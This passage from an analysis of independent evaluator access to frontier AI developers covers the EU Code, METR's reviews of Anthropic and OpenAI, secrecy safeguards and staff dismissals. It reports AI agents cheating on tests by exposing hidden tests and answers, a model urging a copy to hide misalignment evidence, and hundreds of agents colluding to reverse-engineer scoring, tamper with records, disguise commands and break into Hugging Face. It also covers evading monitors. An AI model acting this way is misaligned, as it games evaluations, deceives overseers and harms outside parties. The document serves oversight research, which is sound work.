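The EU Code goes further. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to released models that pose systemic risk. This includes any chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures, neither of which an ordinary customer is likely to get. The companies may not train on the evaluators' test questions without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing models or publishing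 findings, provided the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use what they find to make threats. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

This protects only people whom the company has selected. Signatories have to publish their criteria for judging applications, so researchers can apply without an invitation and see what the company claims to be looking for. A safe harbour for everyone acting in good faith would also protect researchers who were rejected or never applied. But it would cover only research on systems available to customers, so it could not replace a legal duty to give evaluators access to internal systems.

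### Whether the duty would work

Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators design their tests so differently that their results are difficult to compare. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

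The lack of standards for judging whether a model is safe is a good reason not to let auditors certify safety, but a much weaker reason to let companies refuse access. An evaluator can check whether a monitor was running on a given day, or whether a company followed its own framework, without any theory of how a model might escape control. Researchers also need evidence from inside several companies to develop better methods, and a right of access would give them more of it. It makes more sense to require access and published findings now, and to delay formal verdicts on safety until standards exist.

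The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. The chairs who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each released three models a year, and each model needed four separate month-long tests, the work would take 120 team-months, enough to occupy ten specialist teams all year. The chairs also warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover hundreds of models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often have to share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Companies could relieve that part of the shortage at once by raising the limits.

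Supporters of a legal duty reply that it would bring in new evaluators. interface argues that mandatory assessment would give new organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the same argument for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would create a market for independent experts to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, which gives firms time to hire. But the new evaluators may not be good, and a deadline could tempt companies to accept whoever is available. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, having the government run assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

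A government tester can also run out of time. The institute was commenting on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines repeatedly, and developers could then legally release models that it had not finished evaluating.

Developers may also object that compelled disclosure puts their trade secrets at risk. The legal risk is small if the law binds the evaluator to confidentiality. The practical risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret, whether or not the company invited them. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, limited permissions and records of who opened which file can probably keep that risk manageable. The Code and the Illinois Act also let the company choose its evaluator, so it can reject one it considers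 careless or too close to a competitor.

A better argument for the companies is that evaluators have already gained access by invitation. Anthropic invited METR to read data on compute and interview staff in 2026, while Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028, and that audit may get less access. A legal minimum could even reduce access if companies treated it as the most they need to offer. But invitations depend on a company's willingness, and a legal duty matters most for a developer that would rather admit nobody. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of companies offering only the minimum by setting it close to what the more open companies already allow and raising it as they allow more.

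## What limited and deep access have revealed

A right to deep access is justified only if evaluators inside a company learn important things that they could not learn by querying its models from outside. There is little published evidence on whether they do, and most of it comes from METR, which has tested models through an interface, reviewed companies' internal arguments about risk, and worked on site at Anthropic and OpenAI.

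### Ten working days through an interface

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic gave the evaluators access through an API, the interface that lets outside software query a model, for ten business days. That is half the minimum for the lowest level in the 2026 taxonomy of access. The evaluators ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of questions about conceptual reasoning. They wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

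The tasks help answer the first question, because a model that fails at small research problems is unlikely to transform a laboratory. They help much less with the second, which concerns months of work inside the company. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Evaluators can fill some of these gaps with information from the developer, but they are then basing an independent judgement on much less independent data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. METR supplemented this with its own tests, again over ten business days. Checking all the scores in that time would have meant rerunning more than 21 benchmarks a day.

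Evaluators can also run out of hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and the evaluators could not establish the bound. They would have needed more hard tasks, which take longer to build than a pre-release test usually allows. They still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

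Better access to a model doesn't ensure a reliable measurement if the model cheats. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without the usual guardrails and the raw chain of thought. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR counted such attempts.

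| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

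OpenAI also told the evaluators about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI was monitoring its internal deployments extensively, and if it was noticing and reporting such incidents, it would probably notice something worse. But METR warned that if later models seemed to behave better, they might only have learned to evade the monitoring. It wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because that requires "deep access to internal systems".

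### What Anthropic's unpublished evidence added

METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's own arguments about risk. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from its alignment tests. They also sent the company a checklist of assumptions they wanted to rely on and followed up on the answers.

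One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had replied that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, meaning that rewards hardly depended on what it wrote there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have established this by querying Opus 4. But the correction depended on the company's honesty as much as on its openness, because Anthropic's staff found the evidence, not the reviewers.

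The correction affected an important part of Anthropic's argument, the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to, since training could teach it never to put misaligned goals into words. This made the reviewers slightly less confident, but they still agreed the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The number of significant issues fell from six to three between an earlier draft of the review and the final one, as Anthropic dealt with many of the reviewers' objections.

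The reviewers could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. They had also planned to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but a single interview is weak reassurance. If one in five relevant employees knew of a misstatement, the reviewers would have an 80 per cent chance of missing it if they interviewed one employee at random, and about an 11 per cent chance if they interviewed ten.

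In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

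Anthropic had already disclosed that five survey respondents at first gave a more worrying answer, and that it had followed up with them. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it also shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five turned out never to have directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct this.

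The survey's wording was a more serious fault. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 45 per cent or at 1 per cent. METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research, and so create much of the same danger, long before it fully automated anything.

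METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Some unpublished material, such as examples of the model's mistakes, supported this conclusion, but the reviewers relied substantially on evidence from outside the company. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. Deep access thus weakened Anthropic's argument for a conclusion that shallow access supported. Reviewers can combine the two kinds of access in this way only when a model is already on sale. If a company used a model only internally, a survey like this one might be the main evidence anyone had.

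### Six days on the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a narrower subject and much richer data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a known vulnerability to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded.

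OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software from a shared package repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there. Most of those that went looking had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included vulnerabilities that could not be exploited. One agent began leaving messages in the repository, and about 1,200 eventually joined in. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

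METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had reverse-engineered the method for generating flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They therefore looked for ways to fake a legitimate capture or tamper with the records, which led to the attack. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never checked the transcripts in this way.

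Removing the impossible tasks and closing the shared channel would have eliminated two of the conditions that led to the attack. Guarding the answer key more closely would have left the apparent motive in place.

One of the models behind these agents was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested through an interface in June, so the two pieces of work can be partly compared. The June test had already found a strong tendency to cheat, which contributed to the incident. This qualifies Apollo Research's argument that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. But the test did not reveal that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, because METR's tasks did not reproduce OpenAI's internal systems. It also left the evaluators too reassured about OpenAI's monitoring, given that the monitors that read chains of thought were not running on the ExploitGym tests.

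The investigators also corrected mistakes by spending more time on site. METR had first planned a two-day visit, but they returned to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again to get a more complete set of transcripts. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage of one of the agents' projects. The name usually referred to an agent that, at its busiest, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. If the investigators had left after two days, they might have misunderstood who was directing the work.

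Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model. They therefore could not put an agent back in the same position, tell it that nobody would check its transcript, and see whether it still joined the attack. Without such a test, the finding on motive depends on what the agents did and wrote at the time. Some of that record was unreliable because agents had found a way to make one command look like another. They did this, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

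The independent investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page independent report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigators' work, so the two reports are not independent checks on each other.

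### Evidence from training and internal monitoring

Some evidence exists only while a company is training a model. An evaluator with access only to the finished o3 could have measured how often it said it might be in a test, but would not have known that the rate had risen tenfold during reinforcement learning. An evaluator who sees the rise can search that stage of training for tasks that rewarded the model for working out how its answers would be scored.

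The rise does not show that o3 behaved any better when it suspected a test. To find out, evaluators would need to vary only how realistic a situation looked and compare what the model did. The count also covers only the suspicions that o3 put into words. In its 2025 review, METR argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to recognise an evaluation without any written reasoning. A fall in the count would therefore be hard to interpret, because the model might suspect tests less often or might have stopped writing its suspicions down.

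Anthropic has tried to measure how well auditors detect misalignment by having them examine models deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditors, some of whom could see the training data, found the faults. METR was not surprised, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the trials were little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch subtle or rare faults. Even auditors with good access to training data may therefore miss the kind of misalignment that worries evaluators most.

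Examining a company's defences has given clearer results. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and in October it reported that a joint review with Redwood had also found new ones at OpenAI. Such findings are useful even when people disagree about how dangerous a company's models are, because the company can still fix the vulnerabilities.

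### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's shallow and deep work overlap most on Anthropic's research pace. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in its pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. The card included METR's summary of its ten-day test.

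Six weeks later, METR published the results of its assessment inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators spent 11 weeks on it and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The most obvious explanation other than help from AI was that Anthropic had been increasing its computing power more quickly, but the evaluators had seen its figures for training compute and were confident that this did not explain the change. Outsiders could not have made that check with the same data. The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

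These results may be consistent with the system card, although they seem to contradict it. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made the company about 1.8 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. Anthropic's August risk report also put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that METR, using figures in the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In both cases, deep access revealed how close the company was to a doubling that its public statements said it had not reached.

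The estimate is also imprecise. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not carry over to messier work. The evaluators also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Eleven weeks inside the company still produced a better-supported answer than ten days outside.

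METR also examined one model with both limited and deep access. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an API and some information from Anthropic, and judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The longer assessment covered the same snapshot under the name "Model 3 Early". When METR published the pre-release summary in November, it referred readers to the longer assessment for its broader understanding of how far Anthropic had automated AI research. The two assessments are not a fair comparison of the two kinds of access, because one organisation did both at overlapping times and the testers may have known what their colleagues were learning. METR also used the pre-release test mainly to find out what the model could do, and the longer assessment to find out how fast the company was progressing.

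### Whether access produces evidence

In September, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article on how to make the results useful. The title's warning is fair, because an observation is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Anthropic's survey fails that test for any risk below 50 per cent, and METR could not make the answers better evidence by reading the questionnaire.

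But reading the questionnaire showed how little the answers proved. Someone who saw only Anthropic's summary would have taken "none of the participants" as strong reassurance. Deep access can therefore be useful even when the evidence it uncovers is poor, because evaluators can stop relying on a bad argument. The 2025 checklist suggests how to get more from deep access. The reviewers listed the assumptions their conclusion depended on and asked about each one, which exposed the doubtful claim about training pressure.

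Evaluators who spend weeks inside a company may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Thousands of documents and helpful colleagues can make a risk assessment feel thorough even if nobody has examined the most relevant evidence. None of the published cases rules this out, because nobody knows the correct answers to most of the questions METR asked.

In the existing cases, evaluators with more access usually also had more time, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference. A controlled comparison could settle much of the dispute. A developer would randomly assign several teams of similar skill to shallow or deep access, and give them all the same number of days to assess the same model against the same list of claims. The shallow teams would work through an interface, while the deep teams would also get training records, internal systems and time with staff.

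Each team would record its conclusions, and how confident it was in them, before seeing any other team's. The teams with limited access would then read what the teams with deep access had found and record whether they had changed their minds. If they had, the extra evidence mattered. If two teams still disagreed after seeing the same evidence, the cause would be their judgement rather than their access.

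The developer would also have to know about some of the faults in advance. It could plant them by switching off a monitor for part of the traffic in a test environment, or by training a model to misbehave rarely and subtly. It could then record which teams noticed and how many false alarms they raised. Some of the planted faults should be detectable through the interface, or the trial would be biased in favour of deep access.

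One planted fault would not be enough to reliably show the advantage of deep access. Suppose that deep teams find 80 per cent of faults and shallow teams find 30 per cent. With one team of each kind, only the deep team would find the fault 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7). In the other 44 per cent of trials, the teams would tie or the shallow team would do better. With ten faults, the deep team would find eight on average and the shallow team three.

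The AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations embedded at each company. Any disagreements they published would help to show how much the conclusions depend on each team's judgement, but not what deep access adds if every team has it. To show that, at least one team without deep access would have to commit to its conclusions before the others published theirs.

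## Whether secrets can be kept while evaluators look

To judge Anthropic's research pace, METR saw computing figures that competitors would like to have. Companies will be slow to give evaluators such access unless they expect the information to remain secret. They can take many precautions, but most also make the evaluation harder.

### How secrets could escape

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped the ways in which access for evaluators could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the advice of 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project. The framework covers closed models only, and leaves out testing by regulators. It distinguishes seven risks:

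- *Model theft.* Someone gets a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- *Capability reconstruction.* Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- *Model manipulation.* Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and the change affects every later user.
- *Jailbreak.* Someone gets round the safety controls without changing the model.
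- *Accidental exposure.* Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- *Credential compromise.* Someone steals an evaluator's password or access key.
- *Access persistence.* An evaluator's access keeps working after the job has ended, and an attacker exploits it.

The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for three kinds of access.

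| Risk | Querying the model | Seeing training data | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | High | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Low | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
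| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. But if the company gives the evaluator a disposable copy and deletes it after the evaluation, a backdoor in that copy never reaches a customer. Training data is harder to share safely, because the evaluator has to understand it and so learns part of how the model was made. It is also among the evidence that Apollo Research most wants to see.

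The ratings describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. The paper calls them indicative, and they rest partly on expert judgement. The matrix has no row for interviews or for conversations an evaluator overhears. The workshops ended in December 2025, three months before METR first worked inside Anthropic, and the fear that on-site evaluators will pick up know-how has become more pressing since.

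### What has leaked so far

Most of the leaks Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve evaluators. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. OpenAI said the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. A contractor left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone.

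The closest case to an evaluation is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Meta gave them the model's underlying files, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A company hosting an evaluator does not need to hand over those files.

A METR access key stolen in March 2026 gave access only to public models. A company can limit the harm from such a theft by issuing a separate key for each project, tying each key to a physical device and making it expire automatically. These measures barely interfere with the evaluation.

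The RUSI paper gives no example of an evaluator passing a developer's secrets to a competitor. This is only weak evidence that secrets are safe, because there have been few deep evaluations and an idea can leak without leaving a trace. If each evaluation had a 5 per cent chance of causing a leak, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no leaks in ten evaluations.

### Safeguards and what they cost

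Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical security than remote work. A company can't see who else is in a remote evaluator's room, or whether someone is photographing the screen. On its own premises, it can control the room, the computer and who comes in. Working on site therefore makes files safer, though it gives evaluators more chances to overhear things they shouldn't.

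| Safeguard | Leak it stops | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Browsing of unrelated projects; wide access for a thief who steals the evaluator's password | Evaluators must ask before they follow an unexpected lead |
| Company devices | Copies on a laptop that the company does not control | Evaluators may be unable to use their own software or hide their test questions |
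| Logging | Bulk copying; use of an account after the work has ended | The company can see what evaluators are investigating |
| Secure rooms | Photographs and transfers over a network | Work is slower, and evaluators can't consult colleagues elsewhere |
| Screening of material that leaves | Secrets in notes, charts and test results | Delay, and a chance for the company to remove unwelcome evidence |
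| Escorts | Visits to other teams' areas, and overheard conversations | Fewer chance meetings with staff who might raise a concern |
| Vetting | Access for people with ties to a competitor or a hostile state | A smaller pool of evaluators, and a pretext for rejecting critics |
| Cooling-off periods | Fresh secrets carried straight to a competitor | Specialists lose work, and some may decline the job |

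These safeguards protect large secrets much better than small ones. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company lets one megabyte a day leave the secure room, an evaluator would need more than 2,700 years to smuggle them out. But the name of a training method fits in a single sentence, which an evaluator can remember. To protect secrets that can be memorized, the company can only vet evaluators, impose cooling-off periods, rely on the duty of confidentiality or withhold the secret from evaluators.

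Limiting evaluators' access to what their task requires is difficult because they often can't define the task in advance, as METR and Redwood found when they had to return to OpenAI for more transcripts. A workable version would give evaluators everything within a broad subject, such as internal monitoring, and have a named employee answer requests for anything else within a day.

Logging an evaluator's queries can protect the developer's secrets but expose the evaluator's. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of queries, which could reveal an attempt to reconstruct the model. But the queries may contain test questions that the developer should never see. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes some outside tests from which the company retained no data. The EU Code makes this the rule unless evaluators agree otherwise. A compromise would be to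 record which account opened which file, when, and how much it downloaded, but not the text of the questions. Those records would reveal bulk copying of files, but not the extraction of a secret through a few well-chosen prompts.

Hurel and colleagues also propose that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access. This is sensible for evaluators who store transcripts of an unreleased model, but it favours large consultancies over small research groups. Evaluators who keep no data outside the developer's premises have less to secure, so on-site work could spare small groups much of the expense.

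### How courts, banks and nuclear inspectors manage it

In patent lawsuits, software companies have to show their source code to experts working for the other side, which is often a direct competitor. The federal court for northern California has a model protective order for such cases. The owner puts the code on a secured computer, in a secured room, with no internet connection. The experts can search and read the code but can't copy it to any device. They can ask for printouts of the limited portions they need for court filings. People who have seen the other side's most sensitive technical information may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

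This is the closest precedent for reading training code, and it shows that close inspection is possible even between rivals. It is easier than AI evaluation, partly because the expert knows from the patent what to look for, whereas an evaluator may not know what kind of fault to expect. A judge also settles disputes about access and can punish anyone who breaks the order. Evaluators who work by invitation have no one to settle such disputes unless the contract names an arbitrator.

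Bank examiners see confidential information from many competing banks, and governments accept this because they can punish examiners who leak it. A federal examiner who discloses a bank's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and loses the job. Senior examiners may not work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave government. Secrets still leak occasionally. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a former colleague still at the New York Fed passed him confidential supervisory documents. Both men pleaded guilty, Goldman paid New York's financial regulator $50 million, and regulators continued to examine banks.

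Private evaluators in the United States can also go to prison for stealing trade secrets, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, so a careless hint to another company would not qualify. If lawmakers required companies to give outside evaluators access, they could put those evaluators under a duty like the bank examiners', which would give companies less reason to rely on escorts and locked rooms.

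Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes at plants whose equipment is a commercial or military secret. Under the agency's standard agreements, a country may object to a particular inspector. It may also send escorts, provided they do not delay or impede the inspection. Countries that have accepted an additional protocol can arrange "managed access", which lets them cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still do the work needed to give credible assurance.

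AI companies could adopt that condition. A company could hide the details of a training method if it gave the evaluator another way to answer the question, but a refusal that left the question unanswered would break the agreement. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, but AI evaluators have few comparable measurements. To judge whether a scoring rule rewards deception, someone generally has to read the rule or watch how the model behaves under it.

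### Observers, and a bar on working at two companies

Reports in October 2026 on how companies might admit evaluators described precautions that included barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company staff observe them.

An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or copying a scoring rule into a notebook. But in an interview, an engineer who knows that nobody reads the monitor's alerts will hesitate to say so in front of a colleague who may report back to management. A company can't provide the candid conversations that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for if an observer attends every meeting.

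The Californian order deals with this by letting the code's owner watch the experts only to make sure that they do not copy, record or transmit the code. An AI company could likewise post observers where evaluators read files but keep the observers out of interviews. The observers should come from the security department, not the team under review.

The bar on working at two companies at once stops an evaluator from continually carrying new information between them. An evaluator could still leave one company on Friday and start at the next on Monday, so the bar also needs a cooling-off period. How long that should last depends on how quickly secrets lose their value. If competitors would take a year to discover a training method themselves, a three-month break leaves it exposed for the other nine months.

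Such breaks increase the number of evaluators needed, and evaluators are scarce. Suppose that four companies each need a one-month review every quarter by a team of four. Two teams, or eight people, could do all the work by moving between companies. If the cooling-off period ruled out moving, each company would need its own team, for a total of sixteen people. Evaluators who saw only one company would also be unable to notice that its monitoring was much weaker than another's. Separate teams within an evaluation group could still make some of these comparisons by agreeing on common measures and sharing only the results, but they would then have to keep secrets from their own colleagues.

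OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to agreeing to test each other's models, which would make each company's evaluator a competitor. They tried a more limited version in 2025, when each ran alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results. Cooling-off periods would be useless for tests of unreleased models, because the testers would go straight back to building a rival product. The companies would have to restrict access instead, for example by limiting the number of queries, withholding raw reasoning and banning training on the answers.

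Even query access carries a medium risk of theft in RUSI's matrix, and few organisations could exploit it better than another frontier developer. But if two developers tested each other's models, each would have a reason not to misuse its access, because the other could do the same. Such cross-testing could add skilled testers for finished models, where query access is enough. It is a poor substitute for evaluators who read training records, because competitors would want to see those records most.

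### Tests on data the evaluator never sees

An evaluator can sometimes analyze a company's confidential material without seeing it. In the simplest version, the evaluator writes a program that counts, for example, how many practice tasks reward a model for deleting logs. The company runs the program on the whole collection and returns only the count. But the company will want to read the program first to make sure it does not copy the tasks into its output. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne object to this kind of arrangement because it exposes the evaluator's methods to the company.

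Secure enclaves, which Hurel and colleagues list among the controls against model theft, could let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads its test questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and releases a score, with a signed record of which software it ran. Since the company can't read the evaluator's program, it has to limit the output strictly, perhaps to one number per test, or the program could leak the weights a little at a time. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take.

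Totals can reveal individual items too. If a count over every task is 412, and leaving one task out makes it 411, the evaluator knows that task was counted. *Differential privacy*, another control on RUSI's list, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A fairly strict setting might typically shift a count by about 14. That hardly matters if 500 tasks are faulty, but it hides a single faulty task, which may be what the evaluator is looking for.

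Hidden tests also require the evaluator to know what to ask. In the Hugging Face investigation, a program that counted mentions of "PHASEONE" would have returned an accurate number without revealing that PHASEONE was an agent's name. Hidden tests therefore work poorly for investigations, though they suit well-defined questions, such as how an unreleased model scores on a secret set of biology problems.

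The evaluator also needs to know that the company loaded the real model or the complete dataset. An enclave's signed record can prove which file the test used, but someone still has to confirm that the company's products run the same file.

### Sampling training tasks without taking copies

Several of these methods can work together. Suppose a company used 20,000 practice tasks in a reinforcement learning run, and an evaluator wants to know how many of them reward a model for evading oversight, but the company will not let copies of the tasks leave the building.

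1. The company lists the tasks and computes a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It gives the evaluator the fingerprints, which do not reveal what the tasks contain.
2. The evaluator picks 100 training episodes at random from the company's logs and checks that each one used a task on the list. If 5 per cent of episodes had used unlisted tasks, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.6 per cent.
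3. The evaluator draws 600 tasks from the list with its own random numbers. The company has already handed over the fingerprints, so it can't swap an embarrassing task for a harmless one.
4. In a secure room, on a company computer, the evaluator reads each task, its scoring rule and a few of the model's attempts, and marks whether it rewards evasion. At 15 minutes a task, this takes two people about two weeks.
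5. The evaluator leaves with a sheet of 600 fingerprints and 600 marks. The company checks that the sheet contains nothing else, and stores the sampled tasks unchanged.

If three of the 600 tasks reward evasion, the best estimate for the whole collection is 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 290. If none do, the sample could still have missed about 100. Someone who stole the sheet would learn how common the fault was, but not how to build the tasks.

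The stored files also let an evaluator defend a finding months later without keeping a copy. If the company disputes a mark, a second evaluator can go back to the room, use the fingerprint to confirm that the task hasn't changed, and read it again.

The procedure cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they read. After reading 600 tasks, they will know which skills the company is training and roughly how, so they should not go straight to work for a competitor. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare faults. The evaluator could first have a program search all 20,000 tasks for suspicious scoring rules, then read the ones it flags as well as a random sample. The whole procedure depends on the logs in the second step. If the company falsified those as well, the evaluator would need an independent record, such as the computing time the training run used.

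### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safeguards on evaluators do not determine what a company's own staff may tell them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

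The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all from OpenAI's safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

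The other two gave different accounts. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers maintain that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

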